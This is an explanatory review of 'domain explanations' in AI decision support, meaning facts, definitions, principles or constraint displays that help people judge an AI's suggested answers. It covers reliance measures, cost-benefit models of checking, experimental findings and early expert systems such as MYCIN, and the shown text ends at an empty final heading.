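# Domain explanations in AI decision support: giving users knowledge of the subject instead of the AI's reasons

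## What a domain explanation is and how its effects are measured

AI decision support is software that suggests an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. For example, a radiologist sees "tumour likely" beside a scan, a loan officer sees "decline" beside an application, and someone using a search engine sees a one-line answer above the links. Designers usually add text or graphics, most of which give reasons to accept the answer or describe how the software reached it. A domain explanation instead gives the user information about the subject, such as a fact, a principle or the meaning of a term. It does not argue for the suggested answer, and it leaves the user to work out what follows from that information.

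Interest in domain explanations comes from the fact that people often accept wrong AI advice, and the usual explanations have done little to stop them. Few experiments have tested domain explanations in a pure form, and much of the evidence comes from similar methods, such as quoting sources, so it matters what counts as a domain explanation.

### One wrong answer, explained three ways

A user asks a question-answering system which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system retrieves a passage about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander". Vikander did star in it, but she is Swedish, so the answer is wrong. The passage does not mention her nationality. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce an experiment on background information.

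A model explanation is an account of how the model reached its output. It might read: "The words that weighed most in this output were *actress*, *starred* and *Oceans*." A user could notice that "non-Swedish" is missing from the list and become suspicious. But the omission would be a clue about the model, not about Vikander, because a model that did not use the word could still have named the right person.

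A justification gives reasons for the suggested answer. Here it might read: "The article on the film names Alicia Vikander in a leading role. She is an actress and she starred in the film, so she fits the question." Every statement before the "so" is true, but the text leaves out the one condition that the answer fails. A user who doesn't know where Vikander comes from can't notice the omission.

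The domain explanation is shorter: "Alicia Vikander is a Swedish actress." It contains no judgment of the suggested answer. The user compares it with the question, which excludes Swedish actresses, and rejects the answer. To find the right name, the user has to go back to the cast list. If the question had asked for a Swedish actress, the same sentence would have confirmed the answer.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the retrieved passage held enough information for the model to produce an answer, but not enough for a person to assess it. They add the missing background, and state that the goal is not to justify the prediction.

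### The forms it takes

The simplest domain explanation is a definition. A tool that screens loan applications might include a note defining "debt-to-income ratio" as monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax. Writers on expert systems, an older kind of software that applies hand-written rules, call this a terminological explanation.

Suppose an AI reads a positive blood test and suggests "disease likely". A note could explain that when a disease is rare, even an accurate test produces many false alarms, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones. This is a general principle that applies to many cases, and the note contains nothing about this patient. The doctor has to consider how rare the disease is among patients like this one, and then judge whether the suggestion is still reasonable.

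Background facts, the narrowest form of domain explanation, are facts about the subject that a user needs to judge one particular case. Vikander's nationality, for example, settles the question at hand but is of little use for the next one.

The last form is visual. For example, a diagram can show an air traffic controller which headings and speeds would bring aircraft into conflict, with the safe ones left clear. If a computer recommends a heading inside the conflict zone, the controller can see that directly. These displays are called solution spaces. In a dissertation on air traffic control, Klomp derives them from the goals, relationships and constraints of the controller's work.

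These forms divide the work differently between the user and whoever or whatever supplies the explanation. An expert can write definitions and principles once, before anyone knows what the AI will output, but the user then has to work out how they apply to the case. A background fact leaves the user almost no reasoning to do, but a person or system has to find one for each case. A constraint display calculates how the limits of the task apply to the case, so it only works where those limits can be calculated.

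### Where the borders run

Source evidence, which means quotations, passages and search results shown without the AI's verdict or argument, is the closest thing to a domain explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example where it works as well as any domain explanation could. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI recommends "Ulm, Germany", and a passage from a trusted source gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader only has to read the passage to check the answer.

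A passage of source evidence differs from a domain explanation in two ways. It concerns one case, so it doesn't give users a principle they can apply to the next. And in many systems the AI selects the passage, often because it matches the suggested answer. The film article in the Vikander case was source evidence of this kind. It was accurate and relevant but didn't cover the deciding point. Still, the two are similar enough that findings about one bear on the other. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides attempts to reduce misplaced reliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help users understand the AI system and how reliable it is. Domain explanations and source evidence both fit better in the first group.

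A domain explanation is harder to distinguish from a justification, because a true fact about the domain can still favour one answer. Suppose a tool that judges used-car prices labels a car "overpriced" and displays the general principle that cars lose much of their value in the first few years. This true principle pushes the reader towards "overpriced". An equally true principle, that low mileage helps a car hold its value, would push the other way. Neither principle is itself an argument, but if the software picks whichever one suits its verdict, that choice makes the explanation work as a justification.

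A useful test of whether a text is a domain explanation is whether the same text would have appeared if the AI had suggested a different answer. The wording alone is not enough to tell. A glossary entry easily passes this test. A fact that an AI retrieves after settling on its answer may well fail, even when the fact is correct and neutrally worded. In practice this is a matter of degree, and the experiments vary in how much their texts depend on the suggested answer.

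### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers mostly judge an explanation by how people who are given it treat right and wrong advice. The basic measures are proportions. Suppose a person decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI that is right in 75 of them. The person accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones.

| Measure | Proportion | In the example |
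|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | wrong suggested answers that the user accepts, out of all wrong suggested answers | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Underreliance | right suggested answers that the user rejects, out of all right suggested answers | 15 of 75, or 20% |
| Accuracy | correct final decisions, out of all decisions | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Unaided performance | correct decisions without the AI's help, out of all decisions made without it | needs a separate test |

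With two possible answers the first three are tied together. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *U* is underreliance and *O* is overreliance, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

If the person in the example accepted all of the AI's advice without thinking, underreliance would fall to zero, overreliance would rise to 100%, and accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%. Any display that makes people more compliant will raise accuracy, as long as the AI is right often enough. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge the AI's advice.

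The formula doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers, since a user can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. Some studies avoid this problem by asking only whether the user agrees with the AI. Goyal and colleagues count a judgment as accurate when the user disagrees with an incorrect prediction, so a participant who rejects Vikander doesn't have to name the right actress to be counted as accurate.

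Unaided performance can't be inferred from the other figures, because a person can decide well with help and learn nothing from it. For this reason, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured learning separately in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*

Researchers do not fully agree on what overreliance is. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) defines it as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction. *Show me the evidence* also includes handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate, which can't be measured by counting accepted answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views.

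The view they call traditional uses only the AI's answer and the final decision, as the table above does. Ten of the 22 studies use it. Its weakness is that it can't distinguish the AI's influence from coincidence, so a user who would have answered Vikander without any AI counts as overreliant. Another ten studies use the "appropriateness" view, in which people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. It measures how often users switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The remaining two use a "dominance" view, which also starts from the user's initial decision and sorts the results by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

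The choice between the traditional view and the appropriateness view can affect whether a domain explanation's benefit is counted. The user who thought of Vikander unprompted and saw the AI agree changed their answer after reading that she is Swedish, which is the effect the fact should have. The traditional view counts this as a success, but the appropriateness view leaves it out because the user and the AI began with the same wrong answer.

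Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome. They describe two identical loan applications for which an AI predicts that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, accepting the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI they can expect to outperform them, whatever happens later. Their objection is strong for forecasts but much weaker for questions like the Vikander one, where the answer was already settled and one more fact would have revealed the mistake.

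### Why not just ask people whether they trust it?

Many studies ask users to rate their trust in a system, which is easier than counting how often they follow its right and wrong answers. But a trust rating measures a general attitude towards the system, while overreliance means following its wrong answers and underreliance means rejecting its right ones. Two users can both rate a system six out of seven even if one catches most of its errors and the other catches none. Raees and Papangelis add that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway.

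Ratings and behaviour may not move together, so the link between them needs testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately measured how often participants used the AI's predictions and how willing they said they were to rely on it, and hypothesised that the two would rise together. It also hypothesised that people who made more use of the AI's explanations would report more willingness to rely on it. If so, a questionnaire could give higher scores to help that persuades people than to help that lets them check the AI's predictions.

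### Selective engagement

None of these measures shows whether users read the explanation. Users choose which cases to think through and which parts of the help to read, which is called selective engagement. A domain fact that would expose an error doesn't help a user who skips it, and an average over all cases can hide a large benefit in the few cases where users read the explanation.

The term has no settled use, and even "engagement" alone means different things to different authors. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats cognitive engagement as what helps people evaluate information critically and disregard incorrect suggestions. *When not to help* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of long-term collaboration, defines engagement as a number that sets the probability that the user follows the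 advice. This number falls when the advice was redundant and rises when the advice prevented a mistake. Someone who accepts all advice without reading it is therefore fully engaged under the 2025 definition but hardly engaged under the 2024 one.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) comes closer to the sense intended here. It treats attention to explanations as varying from case to case, and raises the possibility that people look more closely when the AI contradicts their first instinct. The term "selective explanations" sounds similar but means something different. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), the system does the selecting, using human input to grey out words that people would consider irrelevant.

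### What the usual explanations add

The main reason to try something else is that the established kinds of explanation achieve little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate experiments, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies tested model explanations, which showed users which inputs pushed the output one way or the other, what change to the input would have flipped it, or which similar cases the data contained. All the studies measured whether people's decisions were correct.

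An AI's answer plus an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, which would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. Most of this improvement came from the AI's answer. Adding the explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the answer alone, which would move an average person to roughly the 54th percentile of the group given only the answer.

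The average gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. The gain was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. Results varied between studies, so explanations may still help with particular tasks even though the average gain is near zero. The meta-analysis included only model explanations, so its results are a reason to look at domain explanations but don't show whether they work.

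An average also cannot show how a small gain arises, but one recent experiment does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also received short explanations in plain language. The researchers had prompted the model to give its verdict and explanation together, so these explanations are justifications in the sense used above.

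With explanations, people accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In terms of the table, underreliance fell from about 30% to 25%, and overreliance stayed at around 60%. Accuracy still rose by roughly three percentage points because the AI was right three times out of four. The best-performing group reached 66.9% accuracy, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

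The experiment also showed half the participants the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, alongside its overall verdict. Seeing these made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, and their rejection of wrong advice dropped from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came from listings where the two assessments agreed. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0% for those listings, even though the researchers had designed the experiment so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing the assessments had no effect when they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments on each trial, so they cannot tell whether people ignored the disagreement or never noticed it.

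They suggest the reason is that both displays described how the system reached its advice and gave no additional evidence about the car. Participants already had the photographs and the specifications. A typical buyer lacks knowledge of the market, such as what cars of that model, age and mileage usually sell for, and no group in the experiment received that information.

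## Theory: why knowledge of the subject might help where a justification does not

People in the used-car experiment accepted around 60% of the wrong advice, whether or not they saw reasons for it. Some researchers attribute results like this to bias: people anchor on the first answer they see, or treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh up, often without noticing, whether an answer is worth checking, and accept it when checking looks like too much work. If they are right, making answers easier to check should reduce overreliance, and giving users a fact about the subject could do this.

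### When a check is worth the effort

Someone who receives a suggested answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but is costly if the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words. The part about checking can be written as an inequality, in which the user checks when

*q* × *B* > *C*.

Here *q* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *B* is what the user gains by catching an error, and *C* is the time and effort needed to check the answer.

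The numbers in this example are invented. The user who asked for a non-Swedish actress thinks the system is wrong one time in four, and would spend up to 240 seconds to avoid a wrong answer. Checking the answer is therefore worth up to 0.25 × 240 = 60 seconds. If the user doesn't know Alicia Vikander's nationality, looking it up on another page takes 90 seconds, so they accept the answer without checking. If the display includes the sentence "Alicia Vikander is a Swedish actress", checking takes only five seconds, so they do it.

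Checking is worthwhile when the system's error rate is above *C* divided by *B*, which is 37.5% without the fact and about 2% with it. A user who knows the fact would therefore check almost any system, rather than only very unreliable ones.

This version assumes that a check always exposes an error. If *d* is the chance that it does, the condition becomes *q* × *d* × *B* > *C*. Rereading the article about the film might take only 20 seconds, but the article doesn't mention Vikander's nationality, so *d* is close to zero and the effort is wasted. A domain explanation can therefore help by making a check quicker or by making it more likely to expose an error.

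A justification often changes *q* instead. A fluent argument makes an error seem less likely, which gives the user less reason to check, and it may not make checking any easier. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much a wrong belief about *q* can matter, though the reviewer in the study was an AI model. When Lijo told the model that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true error rate. Lijo also gave the model exact costs for checking and for missing an error, which people rarely have.

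Users also have trouble correcting a wrong *q*. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. In the model, they learn how reliable the AI is only when they verify, and accepting answers without checking leaves them too optimistic about it. If verifying takes a lot of effort, people may stop doing it and never discover that they should have continued.

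### What the formal models add

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of the inequality. They define a "verification surplus", the net value to a worker of putting effort *s* into checking:

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*).

The first term is the chance that the AI is wrong. The square brackets contain the value of catching an error, which is the sum of the benefit of success *b* and the avoided loss *ℓ*, multiplied by the chance *p*_w that the worker then gets the task right, minus the cost *C*_w of redoing it. The remaining terms are the chance that the effort exposes an error and the cost of that effort.

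The part in square brackets matters for domain explanations because catching an error helps little if the user can't then find the right answer. A user with the cast list open has more reason to read the sentence about Vikander than one who has no way to find the right actress.

Huang and colleagues also show that two workers with nearly the same ability to check the AI's work may rationally act in opposite ways, one verifying it and the other accepting all of it. By the same logic, a small piece of knowledge could have a large effect on people close to switching between verifying and accepting, and none on everyone else.

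Lijo models checking as a search and asks how long a worker should keep looking. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets mistakes through at a rate of 0.85% however good the AI is, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate. Halving the time needed to find a mistake would halve that rate, to about 0.42%. Lijo has not tested this part of the model on people.

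### The maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to its exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result (model estimate, 95% interval) |
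|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Maze size; highlighted path or no path | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76), with no clear effect in medium mazes (0.92; −0.31 to 2.08) or small ones (0.16; −1.68 to 2.17) |
| 2 (340, half of them from study 1) | Highlighted path or the same path in written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium mazes (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and large ones (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57) |
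| 3 (286, of whom 31 were new) | How obvious the path made a mistake, in large mazes | Average overreliance was 0% when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 (114) | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46) |
| 5 (76) | Maze size; type of explanation | People gave up more pay for the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for the highlighted path than for written directions |

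The estimates for studies 1, 2 and 4 are in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points, so they show which effects were larger but not how many more errors people caught.

Study 2 is the most useful for the theory. The written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted path, yet they were no better than no explanation at any maze size, because following them through the maze took too much work. An explanation therefore has to be easy to use as well as contain the right information.

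The 0% in study 3 is striking, but it is based on only about 45 decisions, since 15 people saw the version with the colour change and each received about three wrong suggestions. The estimated effect compared with the bare suggestion was 41.7, with an interval from 5 to 154, so its size is very uncertain.

In study 5, participants chose between 100 credits for working with the AI's suggestion alone and a smaller sum for working with the explanation too. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to find how much pay participants would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for the written directions. The explanations they valued more were generally the ones that had reduced overreliance in the earlier studies.

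Developers have few explanations that people can check with much less work than the task itself takes, Vasconcelos told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). "Maybe we need to build some," she said.

These studies support the cost-benefit account, but none tested a domain explanation. The highlighted path is a model explanation, because it would have led somewhere else if the AI had chosen another exit. The researchers also picked mazes because solving them takes no specialist knowledge. Everyone already knows the one rule that matters, that a path can't go through a wall.

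### Easy and hard decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw feature-based explanations, a common kind of model explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

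The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

where 0.2 is the share expected from random guessing among five professions. A biography on which 84% of people agree scores 0.2, and one on which 52% agree scores 0.6. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

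At the easy end of the difficulty scale, people without highlights had about three times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction as people with them (95% interval 1.3 to 6.8). The benefit of highlights shrank as the biographies got harder. On the hardest ones it disappeared, and people with highlights tended to accept more wrong predictions than people without.

The evidence for this pattern is only moderately strong. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), but when Zhang and colleagues compared both groups with people's unaided answers, separately for easy, medium and hard biographies, they found no significant difference between the groups at any level. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw highlights were also less accurate than they had been without the AI, even on easy biographies.

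### Why the two results do not conflict

Explanations helped only with hard tasks in the maze studies and only with easy ones in the biography study. The results differ because the tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but anyone who keeps going will find the exit. A hard biography may take no longer to read than an easy one, but two or more professions seem plausible, and rereading it may not settle which is right.

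In the inequality, the highlighted path makes *C* small, and *d* is high because everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. Highlighted words are also quick to read, but *d* depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a biography mentions both patients and students, and the AI answers "professor" and highlights "students". A reader who knows that surgeons at teaching hospitals train students can see that the word would also fit a surgeon, while someone who doesn't know this may find the highlight convincing.

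*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point in general terms. It calls the rule that gives the true answer *f* and the rule the model follows *g*, so the model is wrong wherever the two differ. Most explanations are derived from *g*, so they can teach a user how the model behaves. But the paper proves that they can't help people recognise the model's errors unless people bring some knowledge of the task themselves, because even someone who understood *g* perfectly couldn't tell where it goes wrong without knowing something about *f*.

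This proof is the clearest theoretical argument for domain explanations, because they provide information about *f*. It doesn't guarantee that they will work, since people may ignore or misapply the information.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while classifying biographies and predicting incomes with an AI's help. Participants overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the answer, when they knew enough about the highlighted evidence to discredit it, or when they recognised a kind of case that AI tends to get wrong.

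Feature-based explanations increased overreliance in that study. Participants did better when they saw two similar cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers, outperforming both the AI and people working alone. The true answers are information about the task, and the examples reportedly helped people form new ideas about which features mattered. Domain explanations are meant to do something similar. However, the sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning.

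### Do domain explanations let people verify?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer, and that it doesn't matter much whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning accurately. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle, which is slow to find but quick to check.

To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies and mark whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together outperformed either alone (complementary performance). All five comparisons with verifiable explanations, which include trivia questions and the mazes, showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but the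 table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it, because they decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable and had the results in front of them.

In one of Fok and Weld's thought experiments, an AI advises a user on which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. If it shows only the route to the exit it recommends, the user can't tell whether another route is shorter. Fok and Weld expect the display to help only if it shows the shortest route to each exit, so that the user can compare them. That display would also be the same whichever exit the AI recommended, as a domain explanation should be.

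Whether a domain explanation meets their condition depends on its form. A background fact meets it when the fact decides the case, as Vikander's nationality does. A display of a task's limits meets it for any suggestion that breaks one of them. A definition or a general principle usually meets it only in part. A doctor who knows that tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms has reason to doubt a positive result, but can't tell from that whether the patient is ill. No explanation can fully verify a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, because the outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

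Fok and Weld also draw on older research into how groups come to accept a correct answer. It found that the group needs a shared vocabulary or system of rules, enough information to solve the problem, and members who know enough to recognise a correct answer. The person who has the answer also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A justification is an attempt at this demonstration, which can fail if the other three conditions are not met. Definitions, background facts and principles help to meet them.

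Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether new information helps more than clearer wording. They rewrote language models' justifications and measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions, making the text simpler, more structured or more formal had small and inconsistent effects. Adding the results of an outside fact-check improved the score for all three models on both sets of questions, by 0.026 to 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

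This supports the idea that people need information from outside the AI's own argument, but only indirectly, because the raters were AI models. The fact-checks also marked claims as wrong, which makes them more like a second verdict than neutral facts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that domain-specific explanations might help with hard decisions. Their examples, which they did not test, are references to medical literature and diagrams that doctors already use to describe heart murmurs.

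### The case against

A domain explanation adds text that people may not read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, warns that explanations and citations can leave users with a lot of source material to review. When answers are long, people may give up on checking them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants relied more on AI-written lists and summaries when an AI explanation came with them, and the paper suggests that they may have been avoiding the effort of checking.

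Many true facts also don't decide the case, and users can't tell which ones do until they have read them. With the invented numbers from earlier, if only one fact in ten would expose an error, the expected gain from reading one is 0.25 × 0.1 × 240 = 6 seconds, so a user is right to skip a fact that takes ten seconds to read. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that explanations often fail to address the specific gap in a user's knowledge. An expert who writes a glossary in advance has to guess what that gap will be.

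The facts may also be false. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which incorrect explanations led people to trust wrong advice on difficult tasks. The danger is greatest when the same AI supplies both the answer and the fact. If a system wrongly treats Vikander as Danish, it may suggest her name and add that she is a Danish actress. The user sees that the answer fits the fact and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Using a fact from an independent source would avoid this, but someone has to find that fact.

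Even accurate facts can make people overconfident. Goyal and colleagues found that background information raised people's confidence in their wrong judgments as well as their right ones. People who have compared an answer with a fact feel they have checked the answer, even if they misread the fact or it covered only part of the question.

A deeper objection to the cost-benefit account is that it treats overreliance as a choice, when users who don't know they are missing something have no reason to suspect an error. For them *q* is close to zero, and they won't look for a fact however easy it is to find. In an optional survey, 91 of Zhang and colleagues' participants rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong predictions. As difficulty increased, their ratings barely changed, although acceptance of wrong predictions rose steeply. This doesn't refute Vasconcelos and colleagues, who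 allow for unconscious weighing of costs and benefits, but it does suggest that a domain explanation has to be in plain view, because the people who need it most may never ask for it.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If the theory is right, a fact that settles the case should lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. A justification that merely persuades should lead them to accept more of both.

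The benefit should also depend on what readers already know and whether the information helps answer the question. People who already know that Vikander is Swedish should gain little from being told, and a paragraph about her career that leaves out her nationality should help nobody. Goyal and colleagues included such paragraphs, which were on topic but didn't help answer the question, to separate the effect of useful information from the effect of more text.

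Domain facts should help most with decisions that are hard because people lack knowledge, which is where highlighted words failed to help. Researchers could test this by repeating the biography study and adding a relevant fact about the professions to the hard cases. The same fact should help less inside a long passage, and more when a correct answer earns a larger reward, as in the mazes.

The timing of an explanation should matter too. A general principle takes effort to learn once but can help with many later cases, so reading it should be more worthwhile before a long series of similar decisions than before a single one. This is relevant to choosing between feedforward explanations, which give general knowledge before the user judges the case, and feedback explanations, which explain a conclusion the system has already given.

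Finally, the people who benefit should be those who read the fact and use it to check the answer. If overreliance falls just as much among people who skip the fact, the cause is probably something else, such as a general increase in caution. To find out, researchers have to record whether people checked the answer, as well as what they decided. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly lists scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes in its review of earlier experiments.

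## Experiments with rule-based expert systems

Researchers first studied domain explanations in the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s. The designers of these systems developed most of the terms for types of explanation. Later experimenters varied how easily users could access knowledge of the subject, and whether users saw it before or after the system's conclusion. Ease of access and timing should both matter if people consider whether an answer is worth checking.

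### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a drug. Its knowledge consisted mainly of rules, each with conditions, a conclusion and a number for the strength of the evidence. Under one rule, a round, gram-negative bacterium (a type identified by a staining test) is probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8.

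*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces part of a consultation. The program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering, and the program prints the rule it is working on. It has already established that the bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, these findings and an infection caught outside hospital are together strong evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

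Typing WHY again brings up the next goal, which is to use the family to identify the bacterium. The command HOW instead shows where the program got a piece of information. If the doctor asks about the bacterium's ability to grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule, and if the doctor asks about the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

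MYCIN needed little extra code to produce these replies. It worked backwards from a goal to the facts it required, and recorded every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up this record and HOW by moving down it. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. The result was a model explanation that accurately described how the program had reached its conclusion.

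MYCIN could also answer questions unrelated to its reasoning, such as whether blood is a sterile site or which organisms are likely to be found in the throat. These answers were domain explanations because they didn't depend on the patient or the program's conclusions, but doctors got them only if they thought to ask.

### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason because the program works without it. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, takes this example from William Clancey, one of MYCIN's researchers, to show that a replay of the rules can't provide the reasons behind them. A doctor who knows the reason can decide when to break the rule, for instance if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

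When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that the rules recorded what experts concluded but not why the conclusion followed. As Southwick puts it, "shallow rules give shallow explanations". The explanations also included conditions that programmers had added to the rules to make the program run efficiently.

Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, could describe its overall plan, such as looking into a patient's medical history to complete the diagnosis. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a review, warns that such explanations may burden users with too much detail. Other designers added arguments for their systems' decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), another review, reports that researchers credited these arguments with making people more willing to adopt the systems, but cautions that the arguments can persuade users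 instead of giving them knowledge.

Southwick proposes a stricter standard than adoption, which is that a good explanation lets users either act on a conclusion or show that it is wrong. Some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it. Fok and Weld later made a similar argument, that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

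### Knowledge of the subject as a separate part

The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California tried to supply the missing knowledge by changing how engineers built the systems. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris argues that ordinary rules mix facts about the subject, methods for solving problems and definitions of terms. The person who writes a rule combines these in their head and keeps no record, so the system can't separate them to explain itself.

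The project's engineers entered each kind of knowledge separately. A program then derived the specific rules from this knowledge and recorded every step. Their prototype gave advice on improving code in the programming language Lisp. For example, it suggested replacing the command *setq* with *setf*, both of which store a value. A conventional system would contain only the instruction to swap them. The prototype also contained the facts that *setq* works on simple variables, that *setf* works on a more general kind, and that replacing a command with a more general one counts as making code easier to maintain.

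The system could therefore explain the recommendation by saying that *setf* is more general. Paris acknowledges that some programmers don't think the swap makes code easier to maintain. Those programmers can accept that *setf* is more general and still reject the advice, because they can see which step of the argument they disagree with.

Novices also often need definitions before they can answer the system's questions, and experts may want to check that the system uses a term as they do. A rule-based system relies on what the user types in. If a loan officer misunderstands "liquid assets" and enters the wrong figure, the system will reach a wrong conclusion even though it applies its rules correctly. A definition can prevent this error before the system gives any advice.

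### Four types of explanation

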